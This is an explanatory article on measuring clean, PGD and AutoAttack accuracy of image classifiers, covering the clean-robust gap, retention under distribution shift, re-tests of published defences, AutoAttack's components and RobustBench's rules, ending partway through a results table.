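# Clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy under distribution shift: how to read and report robustness evaluations when the test domain changes

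## What clean, PGD and AutoAttack accuracy measure

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that gives each image one label from a fixed list. Small changes to the pixels, often too small for a person to notice, can make an otherwise good classifier give the wrong label. Researchers call images altered this way adversarial examples, and a classifier's resistance to them adversarial robustness. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images that the classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share of test images that it labels correctly even when an attacker may alter them within a stated limit. PGD (projected gradient descent) and AutoAttack are widely used attacks for estimating robust accuracy.

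Most published accuracy figures come from test images of the same kind as the training images, but classifiers in use often receive other kinds. *Generalizability of Adversarial Robustness Under Distribution Shifts* (Alhamoud, Hammoud and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a medical classifier trained on one hospital's images and used in another hospital. Clean and robust accuracy usually both fall when the images change in this way. The gap between them may widen or narrow, and a narrower gap is easy to misread as better robustness.

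### Clean and robust accuracy

Take a test set of n images x₁, …, xₙ with true labels y₁, …, yₙ, and write f(x) for the label that the classifier gives to image x. Clean accuracy is

A = #{ i : f(xᵢ) = yᵢ } / n

where # counts the images that meet the condition. Robust accuracy needs a limit on the attacker as well. The most common one uses the ℓ∞ norm, the largest change to any single value in the image: the attacker may alter every value of every pixel, but none by more than ε. Image files usually store colour values from 0 to 255, and researchers rescale them to run from 0 to 1, so ε = 8/255 lets each value move up or down by 8 of the original steps. With δ for the change that the attacker adds,

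R(ε) = #{ i : f(xᵢ + δ) = yᵢ for every δ with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε } / n

where xᵢ + δ must also remain a valid image, with all its values between 0 and 1. An image counts only if no permitted change spoils its label. Making no change at all (δ = 0) is permitted, so an image that the classifier gets wrong from the start cannot count, and R can never exceed A. The definition is stable across the literature: *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (2025) still uses it in this form.

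Nobody can compute R exactly for a network of useful size. *RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020), which presents a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, points out that the problem is NP-hard (no efficient algorithm for it is known) even for networks with a single layer. Researchers instead run an attack, which searches for a harmful δ. If the search finds one, the image is not robust. If it finds none, the evaluation counts the image as robust, even though the search may have missed a harmful δ. Every attack result is therefore an upper bound on true robust accuracy, and a stronger attack gives a lower and more accurate figure.

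Attacks give an upper bound on robust accuracy, and certificates, which are mathematical proofs that no permitted change can alter a label, give a lower bound. The lower bound is often far below the true value, but the two bounds nearly meet in one example from Croce and Hein (2020), *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*. They attacked a handwritten-digit classifier that had been trained to make such proofs possible. Its certificate guaranteed at least 93.32% robust accuracy, and its accuracy under AutoAttack was 93.96%, so the true figure lies within a range of 0.64 points. The paper that introduced the classifier had reported 96.38%.

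### The PGD attack and its settings

PGD looks for a harmful δ by making the model's loss as large as possible. The loss is the number that training tries to make small, and it is high when the model puts little probability on the true label. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, set out the ℓ∞ version of the update:

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

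The attack starts at the original image or at a random point within the limit. At each step it computes the gradient of the loss L with respect to the image, which gives the direction to move each pixel value to raise the loss. It keeps only the sign of each entry, so every value with a nonzero gradient moves by the same step size α. The projection Π then pulls back any value outside the permitted range. If a pixel starts at 100 and may move by 8, four upward steps of size 2 bring it to 108. A fifth would take it to 110, so the projection returns it to 108.

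The person running the attack chooses the number of steps, the step size, the number of restarts from new random points, and the loss. Papers often print the number of steps after the name, as in PGD-20. These choices can change the measured accuracy considerably. Mądry and colleagues tested one digit classifier at ε = 0.3. With one start, its accuracy was 93.2% at 40 steps and 91.8% at 100 steps. With 20 restarts, it was 90.4% at 40 steps and 89.3% at 100 steps. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, going from 7 steps to 20 lowered the measured accuracy of the same network from 50.0% to 45.8%.

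More steps do not always help, however. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size the loss levels off after a few iterations, so the number of steps is a poor measure of an attack's strength. They also found that PGD can fail with cross-entropy, the usual loss. When a network gives the true label a probability very close to 1, the gradient of this loss becomes so small that it rounds to zero, and PGD stays where it started. In one CIFAR-10 model, the gradient was zero for almost every pixel value. Dividing the model's output scores by a constant made PGD work again without changing any of the model's decisions. Across 43 models, the best of their standard PGD variants left an average robust accuracy of 54.84% with cross-entropy and 50.42% with a loss that compares the score of the true label with the highest score among the other labels.

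These results qualify an earlier conjecture by Mądry and colleagues that no attack relying on gradients would do much better than PGD. They had started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly. The conjecture may hold for networks like theirs, where gradients are informative, but it is unreliable for a defence that makes gradients vanish.

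AutoAttack fixes most of these choices in advance. It runs four attacks with set parameters, three that use gradients and one that only queries the model's outputs, and it counts an image as robust only if the model classifies it correctly under all four. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) notes that AutoAttack is still the standard tool of the RobustBench leaderboard. Its result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because an adversarial example may exist even if all four attacks fail to find one. The attack gap is PGD accuracy minus AutoAttack accuracy on the same model and images. A large positive gap means that PGD missed many adversarial examples. A small gap is weaker evidence that PGD missed few, since both attacks may have missed the same ones. The gap can be negative, because AutoAttack does not include the evaluator's particular PGD run, which may find examples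 that AutoAttack misses.

### Adversarial training and TRADES

Adversarial training is the main way to build a robust classifier. For each batch of training images, it runs PGD against the current network and then updates the weights to lower the loss on the altered images. Mądry and colleagues describe this as a min-max problem, in which the inner maximization finds the change that raises the loss most and the outer minimization finds the weights that minimize that worst-case loss. The resulting network usually has somewhat lower clean accuracy than one trained only on unaltered images.

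TRADES, a method from Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, makes the exchange adjustable. Its training loss is

L(f(x), y) + (1/λ) · max L(f(x), f(x + δ)), with the maximum over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

where f now stands for the network's output probabilities. The first term rewards correct labels on clean images. The second penalises any difference between the output on the clean image and the output on the altered one, whether or not the clean output was right. Raising the weight 1/λ from 1 to 6 on CIFAR-10 took clean accuracy from 88.64% down to 84.92% and PGD-20 accuracy from 49.14% up to 56.61%.

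### Changes in the images, the attack and the classes

The source domain is the data a model was trained on, and the target domain is the different data it is tested on. Alhamoud and colleagues use the same set of labels in both and show the model no target images before the test. In transfer learning, the model trains further on the target data, usually with a new set of labels, so findings from transfer learning may not carry over to their setting.

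Some papers use "distribution shift" more broadly. *OODRobustBench* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) uses it for two kinds of change. In a dataset shift, the images change, for instance through fog, blur or a new viewpoint, while the attack stays the same as in training. In a threat shift, the images stay the same and the attack changes. For example, a model trained against ε = 8/255 may face ε = 12/255, or an attack that distorts colours. A drop in robust accuracy under a threat shift does not show how the model would perform on new images, and an average over both kinds of shift does not show which one caused the drop.

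Neither A nor R is defined for images of classes that the model never learned. A CIFAR-10 model, for example, has no correct label for a picture of a mushroom. In *Better the Devil you Know*, Sehwag, Bhagoji and colleagues (2019) measured how often an attacker could make a model give such images a label of the attacker's choice. Against defended models, the success rate was up to four times as high as with images of familiar classes. This is a serious weakness, but one cannot subtract such a rate from a robust accuracy. Li and colleagues exclude unseen classes from their benchmark. Unless otherwise stated, distribution shift below means that the images change while the labels and the attack limit stay the same.

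### The clean-robust gap and retention

Every robust image is also a correct one, so subtracting R from A leaves exactly the images that the model gets right but an attacker can spoil. This share, A − R, is the clean-robust gap. (Some papers use similar words for something else: the "robust generalization gap" in *Adaptive Causal Alignment for High-Confidence Adversarial Training* (2026) is robust accuracy on the training set minus robust accuracy on the test set.)

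Zhang and colleagues built TRADES on the same subtraction, written in terms of errors. They split robust error into natural error, the share of images that the model gets wrong without any attack, and boundary error, the share that it gets right but that lie within ε of the line where its decision changes:

1 − R = (1 − A) + (A − R)

The last bracket is the boundary error, which equals the clean-robust gap. Their theory treats two classes, but the decomposition holds for any number of classes. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues, with 87.3% clean and 45.8% PGD-20 accuracy, has a natural error of 12.7 points and a measured boundary error of 41.5, for a total robust error of 54.2. A stronger attack could only increase the measured boundary error. In the TRADES example above, the heavier weight added 3.72 points of natural error and removed 11.19 points of measured boundary error, so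 robust accuracy rose by 7.47 points.

The gap depends on how many images the model gets right in the first place. Retention corrects for this by dividing instead of subtracting:

ρ = R / A

The ratio of robust to clean accuracy, ρ, is the share of correct predictions that survive the attack. Many papers report its complement, the attack success rate, which is 1 − ρ when the evaluator attacks only correctly classified images. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) defines the rate this way and reports it beside clean and robust accuracy. *RobustBlack* (2024) prefers the attack success rate to robust accuracy on the ground that a model's clean performance affects robust accuracy as much as its intrinsic robustness does. A reader has to check which images the evaluator counted, because a model with 80% clean accuracy and 60% robust accuracy on the full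 test set has 75% robust accuracy on the images it already classifies correctly.

*Addressing Neural Network Robustness with Mixup and Targeted Labeling Adversarial Training* (2020) uses the retention ratio for both attacks and ordinary image corruptions, but warns that it hides clean accuracy, since an untrained model that guesses at random would score 1. In a toy problem from Zhang and colleagues, for example, points lie evenly on a line, and the correct label alternates between two classes in strips of width ε. The best possible classifier for clean data gets every point right, but an attacker can make it get every point wrong, so A is 100%, R is 0% and retention is 0. A classifier that always answers "positive" gets half the points right and an attacker can't change its answer, so A and R are both 50%, the gap is zero and retention is 1.

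The 2020 paper's safeguard is to compare the ratio only between models with similar clean accuracy. This is rarely possible under a distribution shift, because clean accuracy also changes. The comparison then needs clean and robust accuracy on both source and target images, and a way to combine the four numbers.

### Splitting a fall in robust accuracy

Since R = ρA, the fall in robust accuracy from source s to target t is ρₛAₛ − ρₜAₜ. Subtracting ρₛAₜ and adding it back gives

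Rₛ − Rₜ = ρₛ(Aₛ − Aₜ) + Aₜ(ρₛ − ρₜ)

The first term is the drop in robust accuracy that the fall in clean accuracy would cause if retention stayed at its source value. The second is the drop caused by lower retention among the target images that the model classifies correctly before the attack.

Take an invented classifier that trained on daylight photographs and then meets five other kinds of picture. Accuracies and losses are in percentage points.

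| Test images | Clean accuracy A | Robust accuracy R | Gap A − R | Retention ρ | Fall in R | Clean-accuracy term | Retention term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight photographs (source) | 80 | 60 | 20 | 0.75 | – | – | – |
| Paintings | 60 | 45 | 15 | 0.75 | 15 | 15 | 0 |
| Compressed photographs | 80 | 40 | 40 | 0.50 | 20 | 0 | 20 |
| Night photographs | 40 | 20 | 20 | 0.50 | 40 | 30 | 10 |
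| Thermal images | 20 | 10 | 10 | 0.50 | 50 | 45 | 5 |
| Blurred photographs | 60 | 60 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 | 15 | −15 |

On paintings, the gap between clean and robust accuracy narrows from 20 points to 15, although an attacker can still spoil a quarter of the correct predictions. The gap is more misleading on thermal images, where it halves to 10 points even though the share of correct predictions an attacker can spoil doubles from a quarter to a half. It shrinks only because the model gets so few thermal images right even without an attack. On night photographs, the gap stays at 20 points while robust accuracy drops by 40.

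Retention can also mislead, as the blurred photographs show. Suppose that blur makes the model fail on exactly the images that an attacker could already have spoiled, and doesn't affect the rest. Retention then rises to 1, which offsets the fall in clean accuracy, but the model withstands attack on the same number of images as before. The images that a model still gets right after a shift are a selected group, probably the easier ones, so a rise in retention may only reflect which images dropped out.

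The size of the two terms also depends on an arbitrary choice. One can just as well hold retention at its target value and weight the second term by source accuracy:

Rₛ − Rₜ = ρₜ(Aₛ − Aₜ) + Aₛ(ρₛ − ρₜ)

For the night photographs this gives 20 and 20 instead of 30 and 10. The two versions differ by (Aₛ − Aₜ)(ρₛ − ρₜ), here 10 points, a joint effect that each version assigns to a different cause. One remedy is to average them, which gives 25 and 15. This is the Shapley value for two factors, a rule from game theory that averages each factor's contribution over all possible orders. *Why did the Model Fail?* (2022) uses the rule to divide a model's change in performance between source and target among several causes. As long as some predictions survive the attack in both domains, each term has the same sign in either order, so the claim that retention fell holds in both versions, but the share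 of the damage explained by lost clean accuracy changes from three quarters to half.

Neither version corrects for a weak attack. Measured retention is an upper bound on true retention in both domains, and the error may be larger in one than in the other. Suppose that true robust accuracy on the daylight photographs is 56% but accuracy under PGD is 60%, while on the paintings both are 42%. True retention is 0.70 in both domains, so the true fall of 14 points comes entirely from lower clean accuracy. The measured fall is 18 points, 3 of which are wrongly attributed to lower retention.

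## Published defences tested again with AutoAttack

Measured robust accuracy can be far higher than true robust accuracy even when the test and training images come from the same source. In 2020, Croce and Hein collected more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers, most from recent conferences, that proposed defences against adversarial examples. They ran AutoAttack on each classifier with the dataset and ε from its original paper. They obtained the original networks where they could and retrained the others with the published code. They used the full test set for every dataset except ImageNet, for which they used 1,000 images.

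### Claimed and re-tested accuracy

Forty-nine of the models were deterministic, meaning they always give the same output for the same image. For 48 of these, robust accuracy was lower under AutoAttack than in the original paper. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 models and more than 30 points for 8. Most of the others lost between 2 and 7 points. For the one exception, the two figures differed by 0.03 points, and the original evaluation used a PGD variant with 180 restarts of 200 steps, which takes much more computation than AutoAttack.

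The most extreme case was a handwritten-digit classifier by Taghanaki and colleagues (2019), whose robust accuracy fell from a claimed 64.25% to 0.00% when tested again. On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack reduced the accuracy of Wang and Zhang's (2019) bilateral adversarial training from a claimed 66.9% to 26.93%, and that of Zhang and Xu's (2020) defence from a claimed 68.7% to 36.45%.

The re-test also changed the ranking of the defences. These two had the highest published robust accuracies of the CIFAR-10 models at ε = 8/255, but under AutoAttack both scored lower than the much older adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues, which dropped only from 47.04% to 44.04%. In all, seven models at this ε had published accuracies above 47.04% but scored below 44.04% under AutoAttack.

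The table gives six of the CIFAR-10 results, including those for models by Carmon and colleagues (2019), Pang and colleagues (2020), Atzmon and colleagues (2019) and Xiao and colleagues (2020). The four middle columns show robust accuracy when each part of AutoAttack runs alone on the whole test set. APGD-CE is a form of PGD that uses cross-entropy and adjusts its own step size. APGD-T uses a different loss and targets particular wrong labels. FAB-T searches for the smallest change to the input that causes a misclassification, and Square uses no gradients.

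| Model | Clean | Claimed | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmon and colleagues | 89.69 | 62.5 | 61.74 | 59.54 | 60.12 | 66.63 | 59.53 |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14 | 47.04 | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
| Wang and Zhang | 92.82 | 66.9 | 69.62 | 29.73 | 29.10 | 66.77 | 26.93 |
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52 | 31.4 | 89.48 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 35.82 | 0.00 |
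| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30 | 43.17 | 79.67 | 41.16 | 40.73 | 47.99 | 40.22 |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28 | 52.4 | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

Croce and Hein (2020) warn in *AutoAttack*, the documentation of their code, that some claimed figures come from a subset of the test images or from a different network trained with the same defence. A difference of a point or two between claimed and re-tested accuracy may therefore have nothing to do with the attack, but a difference of 30 points is far too large to explain this way. The re-test used only original test sets, so it does not show whether PGD's error grows or shrinks when the images change.

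The same documentation lists defences that Croce and Hein tested later in 2020. The accuracy of one, by Jin and Rinard, fell from a claimed 71.22% to 1.35%. For many other new entries, the claimed and retested accuracies agree almost exactly, for example 65.87% and 65.88% for a large network by Gowal and colleagues. Researchers had probably begun to run AutoAttack, or an equally strong attack, before they published.

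### Why PGD overstated robustness

Some evaluations used too little computation. Croce and Hein note that most papers relied on PGD alone or on weaker related attacks such as the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which takes a single step. An attack that runs for only a few steps may stop just before the model's prediction changes.

Extra steps help only if the step size suits the network. With a large fixed step, PGD jumps back and forth across a maximum of the loss, and with a very small one it may run out of steps while still near the starting point. Croce and Hein ran PGD for 1,000 steps at seven fixed step sizes, from ε/100 to 2ε, on networks trained by Mądry and colleagues' method and by TRADES. At every step size, the loss PGD reached tended to level off too low. Their own version of PGD, Auto-PGD (APGD), reached a higher loss at every budget from 25 to 1,000 steps.

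However, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across the 43 models, average accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard PGD variant with cross-entropy and 54.00% under APGD with the same loss. When Croce and Hein kept APGD but replaced cross-entropy with a new loss, the average fell to 48.53%.

The gradient of cross-entropy shows where the problem lies. Let zᵢ be the network's raw score, or logit, for class i, and pᵢ the probability that it computes from the logits. Then

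∇ₓ CE = (p_y − 1) ∇ₓ z_y + Σ_{i≠y} pᵢ ∇ₓ zᵢ

Large logits are enough to make p_y round to 1 and all the other probabilities round to 0, and every term of the cross-entropy gradient is then zero. PGD worked on the CIFAR-10 model by Atzmon and colleagues only after Croce and Hein had scaled down its logits. APGD-CE lowered the model's accuracy only from 81.30% to 79.67%, because better step sizes don't help when the gradient is zero, while AutoAttack lowered it to 40.22%. Atzmon and colleagues had claimed 43.17%, so their own evaluation must have used something better than plain cross-entropy.

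Vanishing cross-entropy gradients are one form of gradient masking, also called gradient obfuscation. A network masks its gradients when they give an attacker no useful direction even though harmful changes exist. For example, a defence may round every pixel value to one of a few levels before the image reaches the network. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero almost everywhere, but a larger change within ε can move the pixel to the next level and cause a misclassification. The model by Xiao and colleagues fails differently. Its accuracy under FAB-T, which depends on gradients, equals its clean accuracy, so that attack found no adversarial examples, but Square reduced accuracy to 20.44%.

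On the Wang and Zhang model, APGD-CE left accuracy at 69.62% and Square left it at 66.77%, both close to the claimed 66.9%. APGD-CE uses gradients and Square does not, but their agreement did not guarantee that the estimate was right. Untargeted APGD with the new loss lowered accuracy to 36.58%, and the targeted version, APGD-T, which tries one wrong label at a time, lowered it to 29.73%. The change of loss therefore accounts for about 33 of the 40 points between APGD-CE and APGD-T, and targeting accounts for about 7.

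### The four attacks, step by step

AutoAttack first runs the model on the unmodified images and counts every wrong answer as an error. It then runs APGD-CE, APGD-T, FAB-T and Square in that order, each only on the images that the model still classifies correctly. Different attacks often succeed on different images, so accuracy under all four can be lower than under any one of them. For the Wang and Zhang model, accuracy was 29.10% under the best single attack and 26.93% under the four together.

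**APGD-CE.** Each iteration takes a gradient step and then mixes it with the previous movement:

u = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + η · sign(∇ₓ L(x⁽ᵏ⁾, y)) )

x⁽ᵏ⁺¹⁾ = Π( x⁽ᵏ⁾ + 0.75 (u − x⁽ᵏ⁾) + 0.25 (x⁽ᵏ⁾ − x⁽ᵏ⁻¹⁾) )

Here L is cross-entropy, Π is the projection back into the permitted range, and the last term is momentum, which carries over part of the last move. The step size η starts at 2ε, the full width of the range in which a pixel value may move, so the attack first explores widely. It runs for 100 iterations and reviews η at fixed checkpoints, after 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99 iterations. It halves η in either of two cases:

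- fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss, or
- the last checkpoint left η unchanged and the best loss has not improved since.

For example, at least 17 of the first 22 steps must raise the loss for η to stay at 2ε. After each halving, the attack restarts from the image with the highest loss so far. The checkpoints come closer together towards the end, when the attack is refining a good candidate.

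**APGD-T.** This attack uses the same step-size rule with a different loss, the difference of logits ratio (DLR). Let z₍₁₎ ≥ z₍₂₎ ≥ z₍₃₎ ≥ … be the logits in descending order. The untargeted form is

DLR = −( z_y − max_{i≠y} zᵢ ) / ( z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ )

For a correctly classified image, the loss lies between −1 and 0, and it becomes positive only when another class overtakes the true one. With logits of 5, 3, 2 and 1, where the first belongs to the true class, the loss is −(5 − 3)/(5 − 2), or about −0.67. Multiplying all the logits by 100 doesn't change it, because the numerator and denominator grow by the same factor. Adding a constant to every logit changes neither this loss nor cross-entropy, but scaling the logits does change cross-entropy. With logits of 500, 300, 200 and 100, the probability of the true class is so close to 1 that the gradient of cross-entropy rounds to zero.

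The targeted form aims at one particular wrong class t:

DLR_t = −( z_y − z_t ) / ( z₍₁₎ − (z₍₃₎ + z₍₄₎)/2 )

APGD-T runs once for each of the nine wrong classes with the highest logits on the original image. Croce and Hein chose the targeted version because it beat the untargeted one in 35 of 36 comparisons on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. The gain exceeded 12 points for one model.

The targeted Fast Adaptive Boundary attack (FAB-T) searches for the smallest change that makes the model classify an image as the target class, and AutoAttack accepts the result if the change is within ε. At each iteration, the attack approximates the boundary between the true class and the target class by a flat surface, then moves towards that surface while staying as close to the original image as possible. It also tries nine target classes. An untargeted version needs a gradient for every class at every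 iteration, which takes too much computation with 100 or 1,000 classes.

The last attack, **Square Attack**, uses only the logits. It changes a randomly placed square of the image, keeps the change if the loss improves, and repeats this with smaller squares as the run goes on. It stops after 5,000 queries. Because it doesn't use gradients, it can succeed against a network that masks them.

### Datasets with few or many classes

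The untargeted DLR loss contains the third-largest logit, so it needs at least three classes. This limit is easy to overlook because the standard benchmarks have at least ten. Changing the denominator would not make the loss work for two classes. If adding a constant to both logits leaves a loss unchanged, the loss can depend only on the difference between them. If rescaling the logits also leaves it unchanged, it can depend only on the sign of that difference. Such a loss would be flat everywhere except at the decision boundary, and its gradient would be useless.

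The targeted loss needs a fourth class for a similar reason. If it kept the untargeted denominator and the target were the third-ranked class, the numerator and denominator would both equal z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ for a correctly classified image, and the loss would stay at −1. Averaging the third and fourth logits in the denominator avoids this.

The default of nine targets covers the nine wrong classes in a ten-class dataset. With seven classes, an evaluator has to reduce the setting to six for both APGD-T and FAB-T, which doesn't weaken the attack because six targets cover every wrong class. With three classes, APGD-T is impossible, but the untargeted DLR attack can replace it. With two, only APGD-CE, FAB and Square remain, so the evaluation loses DLR's protection against large logits. The evaluator can then test whether dividing the logits by a constant makes APGD-CE stronger, as it did for PGD on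 the Atzmon model.

Early versions of the code gave no helpful warning in these cases and could crash with an indexing error. The current code compares the number of classes with the settings before the attacks start. Croce and Hein's documentation also describes a "custom" mode in which the user selects the attacks. A result from this mode should come with its settings, because readers can't tell from the name "AutoAttack" which attacks ran.

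On datasets with many classes, such as CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, AutoAttack's default settings cover only a fraction of the possible target classes. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (2024) points out that AutoAttack picks its nine targets by the model's confidence. An image may be easier to push into a class that the model initially ranks lower. Torchattacks, another library of attack code, sets the number of targets in its APGD-T to the number of classes minus one, so on CIFAR-100 its version tries 99 targets while AutoAttack's version tries 9.

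### RobustBench's rules and its warning flag

For its ℓ∞ rankings, the RobustBench leaderboard fixes ε at 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 and at 4/255 for ImageNet. Its organisers do not accept every model. Croce and colleagues require that a classifier

- has gradients that are in general not zero,
- gives the same output each time it receives the same image, and
- does not solve an optimization problem while it classifies.

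Defences that break these rules often make gradient attacks harder without making the model much more robust. No standard attack evaluates all of them reliably, so each needs an adaptive attack designed for it. The rules exclude most randomised defences and many that adapt at test time. Croce and colleagues acknowledge that these exclusions may bias the leaderboard, but they preferred a smaller set of reliable figures to an open list with inflated ones. Submitters must also describe the method in a public paper and share the trained network. The organisers then run the evaluation themselves.

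AutoAttack can overestimate a model's robust accuracy even when the model satisfies all three rules. Gradient attacks have all the information that Square has, plus the network's gradients, so Square should find few adversarial examples that they miss. On the model by Xiao and colleagues, however, Square lowered robust accuracy by more than 10 further percentage points. Croce and colleagues took this as a sign that the gradients were unreliable and ran Square again with 30 restarts instead of one, which lowered robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40%. Both figures, like the earlier estimate of 52.4%, are upper bounds on the network's robust accuracy.

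After this case, the organisers added a warning to the code that appears whenever Square lowers robust accuracy more than 0.2 points below the result of the gradient attacks. In 2021 the Xiao model was the only leaderboard entry with this warning. The warning depends on disagreement between attacks, so it does not appear if all four fail on the same images. For this reason, RobustBench also accepts results from outside evaluators and lists the lowest known robust accuracy in a separate column.

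### The objection that the altered images are easy to detect

Lorenz, Straßel and colleagues (2022) argue in *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* that AutoAttack at ε = 8/255 is unrealistically strong, because it changes images so much that a simple detector would stop nearly every attack in practice. Their detector uses a Fourier transform to split an image into coarse and fine patterns, then passes the strengths of these patterns to a standard classifier. One version analyses the image, and another analyses the network's internal activations. They measure how often an altered image both fools the network and escapes the detector.

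On CIFAR-10, AutoAttack fooled the network on every image, but a random forest (a classifier built from many decision trees) that examined the pixels detected all of the attacked images. With detection, the success rate was 53.33% for DeepFool and 42.67% for the Carlini-Wagner attack, two methods that look for small changes instead of using the whole of ε. Lorenz and colleagues also tried other values of ε and larger images. They found that AutoAttack's changes were easier to detect at higher resolution, and they doubt that CIFAR-10 results carry over to practical applications.

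The same experiments gave similar results for some other attacks. With the pixel detector on CIFAR-10, the combined success rate was also 0.00% for both FGSM and PGD. On ImageNet images reduced to 64 × 64 pixels, it was 4.33% for both PGD and AutoAttack. The detector seems to pick up changes that use the full ℓ∞ limit, so the objection applies to most PGD results as well. The networks were also undefended. DeepFool's complete success suggests that changes much smaller than 8/255 can fool such networks, so most of the change AutoAttack was allowed to make was unnecessary.

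Robust accuracy counts an image only if the classifier labels it correctly under every change within ε, including changes a detector would notice. A classifier with a detector is a different system, and measuring its robustness requires attacks that try to evade both parts. Lorenz and colleagues attacked only the classifier, so their low success rates do not show how well the combined system would withstand an attacker who knew about the detector.

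The objection is stronger as a warning about how to interpret the score in practice. An attacker who wants to go unnoticed may prefer small changes, but one who can put a sticker on an object has no reason to stay within ε. Croce and colleagues describe robustness to small ℓₚ changes as necessary but not sufficient, and say that a good score on RobustBench does not guarantee safety in real use.

### Stronger and cheaper attacks up to 2026

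Several later attacks give lower robust accuracy, use less computation, or do both. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) learns good starting points from earlier successes against the same model and drops images that are hard to attack. On nearly 50 defended models, it reported lower robust accuracy than existing methods in every case, with about a tenth of the iterations. *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* (2025) lets the search temporarily exceed ε and then brings it back within the limit, which can find adversarial examples that an ordinary search misses. On 105 robust models, it reported a higher success rate than AutoAttack's, with 38.3 times less forward computation and 15.9 times less backward computation.

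In *Less is More?* (2025), Melis, Scionis and colleagues tested how much each attack in AutoAttack adds to the success rate and to the computation required, using 1,000 CIFAR-10 images and four networks. For one adversarially trained network, APGD-CE alone reached a success rate of 28.6% at ε = 8/255, and adding APGD-T raised it to 32.2%. FAB-T and Square did not raise it further, but they increased the average number of forward and backward passes per image from 1,440 to 6,683. The pattern was almost the same for two other robust networks. On the fourth network, which was known to obfuscate its gradients, Square raised the success rate from 75.6% to 86.5%.

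Melis and colleagues conclude that, for standard robust models, running the full sequence adds too little to justify its compute. Shortening it is reasonable for repeated tests of a familiar kind of network, but an evaluator often does not know beforehand whether a new model masks its gradients. Leaving out Square also removes the comparison on which RobustBench's warning depends. The slower of the two remaining attacks may also come to need less compute. In *Breaking the Trade-off between Performance and Cost with an Improved Untargeted APGD*, Al-Najjar and Jelasity (2026) use an untargeted attack that starts with cross-entropy and then switches to another loss. They report that this attack, which needs little compute, is almost as effective as the targeted one.

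None of these methods had displaced AutoAttack as the usual reference by 2026, although Croce and colleagues had said they would adopt a new parameter-free attack if it consistently did better with a similar amount of computation. The standard version of AutoAttack is the common choice only for deterministic classifiers. *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* evaluates its own randomised model with a separate version and treats the leaderboard's figures only as context. The models have changed more than the test. In 2021 the leading CIFAR-10 entry had 92.23% clean accuracy and 66.58% accuracy under AutoAttack. By 2026, the largest training runs for robust CIFAR-10 models had used 300 million different images, most of them synthetic.

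Testing with the same standard attack keeps results from different years comparable, even where a newer attack would give a more accurate figure. If one model is tested with AutoAttack and another with a stronger successor, the second will look worse just because the attack was stronger. An evaluator who uses a newer attack can avoid this by also running AutoAttack and reporting both results.

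## Ten models under four attacks, before and after a shift

In the 2024 conference version of OODRobustBench, Li and colleagues ran PGD and AutoAttack on ten models, using both source and shifted images. They did this to check MM5, a fast attack they used for the rest of the benchmark, but the results also show how the attack gap changes under a shift, which the 2020 re-test did not settle.

### The ten models

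All ten models are from the RobustBench leaderboard and were adversarially trained with ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and 4/255 on ImageNet. The attacks on the shifted images use the same limits. CW-100 is probably PGD-100 with the Carlini-Wagner loss, which is the highest wrong-class logit minus the true-class logit.

Each shifted accuracy is an equally weighted average of accuracy on new images and accuracy on corrupted images. The new images come from four sets, which include artistic renditions of familiar objects. The corrupted images cover 15 corruptions, such as fog, blur and noise, at the third of five severity levels. The table's caption mentions only the corruptions, but its column heading is the benchmark's symbol for the combined average. The clean accuracies also nearly match the benchmark's main results, for example 65.0% and 64.96% for the CIFAR-10 model Wong2020Fast.

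Each arrow below goes from accuracy on source images to accuracy on shifted images, in percent. The model names are RobustBench's identifiers, which begin with the first author's name and the year.

| Dataset | Model | Clean | PGD-100 | CW-100 | MM5 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Wong2020Fast | 83.3 → 65.0 | 46.6 → 27.6 | 46.3 → 27.3 | 43.3 → 25.0 | 43.2 → 24.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | Engstrom2019Robustness | 87.0 → 70.6 | 52.3 → 31.7 | 52.6 → 31.8 | 49.7 → 29.3 | 49.3 → 29.1 |
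| CIFAR-10 | Huang2020Self | 83.5 → 65.0 | 56.2 → 34.4 | 54.0 → 32.9 | 53.0 → 31.8 | 52.9 → 31.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Sehwag2021Proxy_R18 | 84.6 → 67.0 | 58.7 → 37.8 | 57.2 → 36.5 | 55.7 → 34.8 | 55.6 → 34.6 |
| CIFAR-10 | Wang2020Improving | 87.5 → 70.5 | 62.6 → 40.3 | 58.7 → 37.1 | 56.8 → 35.1 | 56.3 → 34.7 |
| ImageNet | Salman2020Do_R18 | 52.9 → 21.4 | 29.8 → 9.5 | 27.3 → 8.5 | 25.5 → 7.7 | 25.3 → 7.5 |
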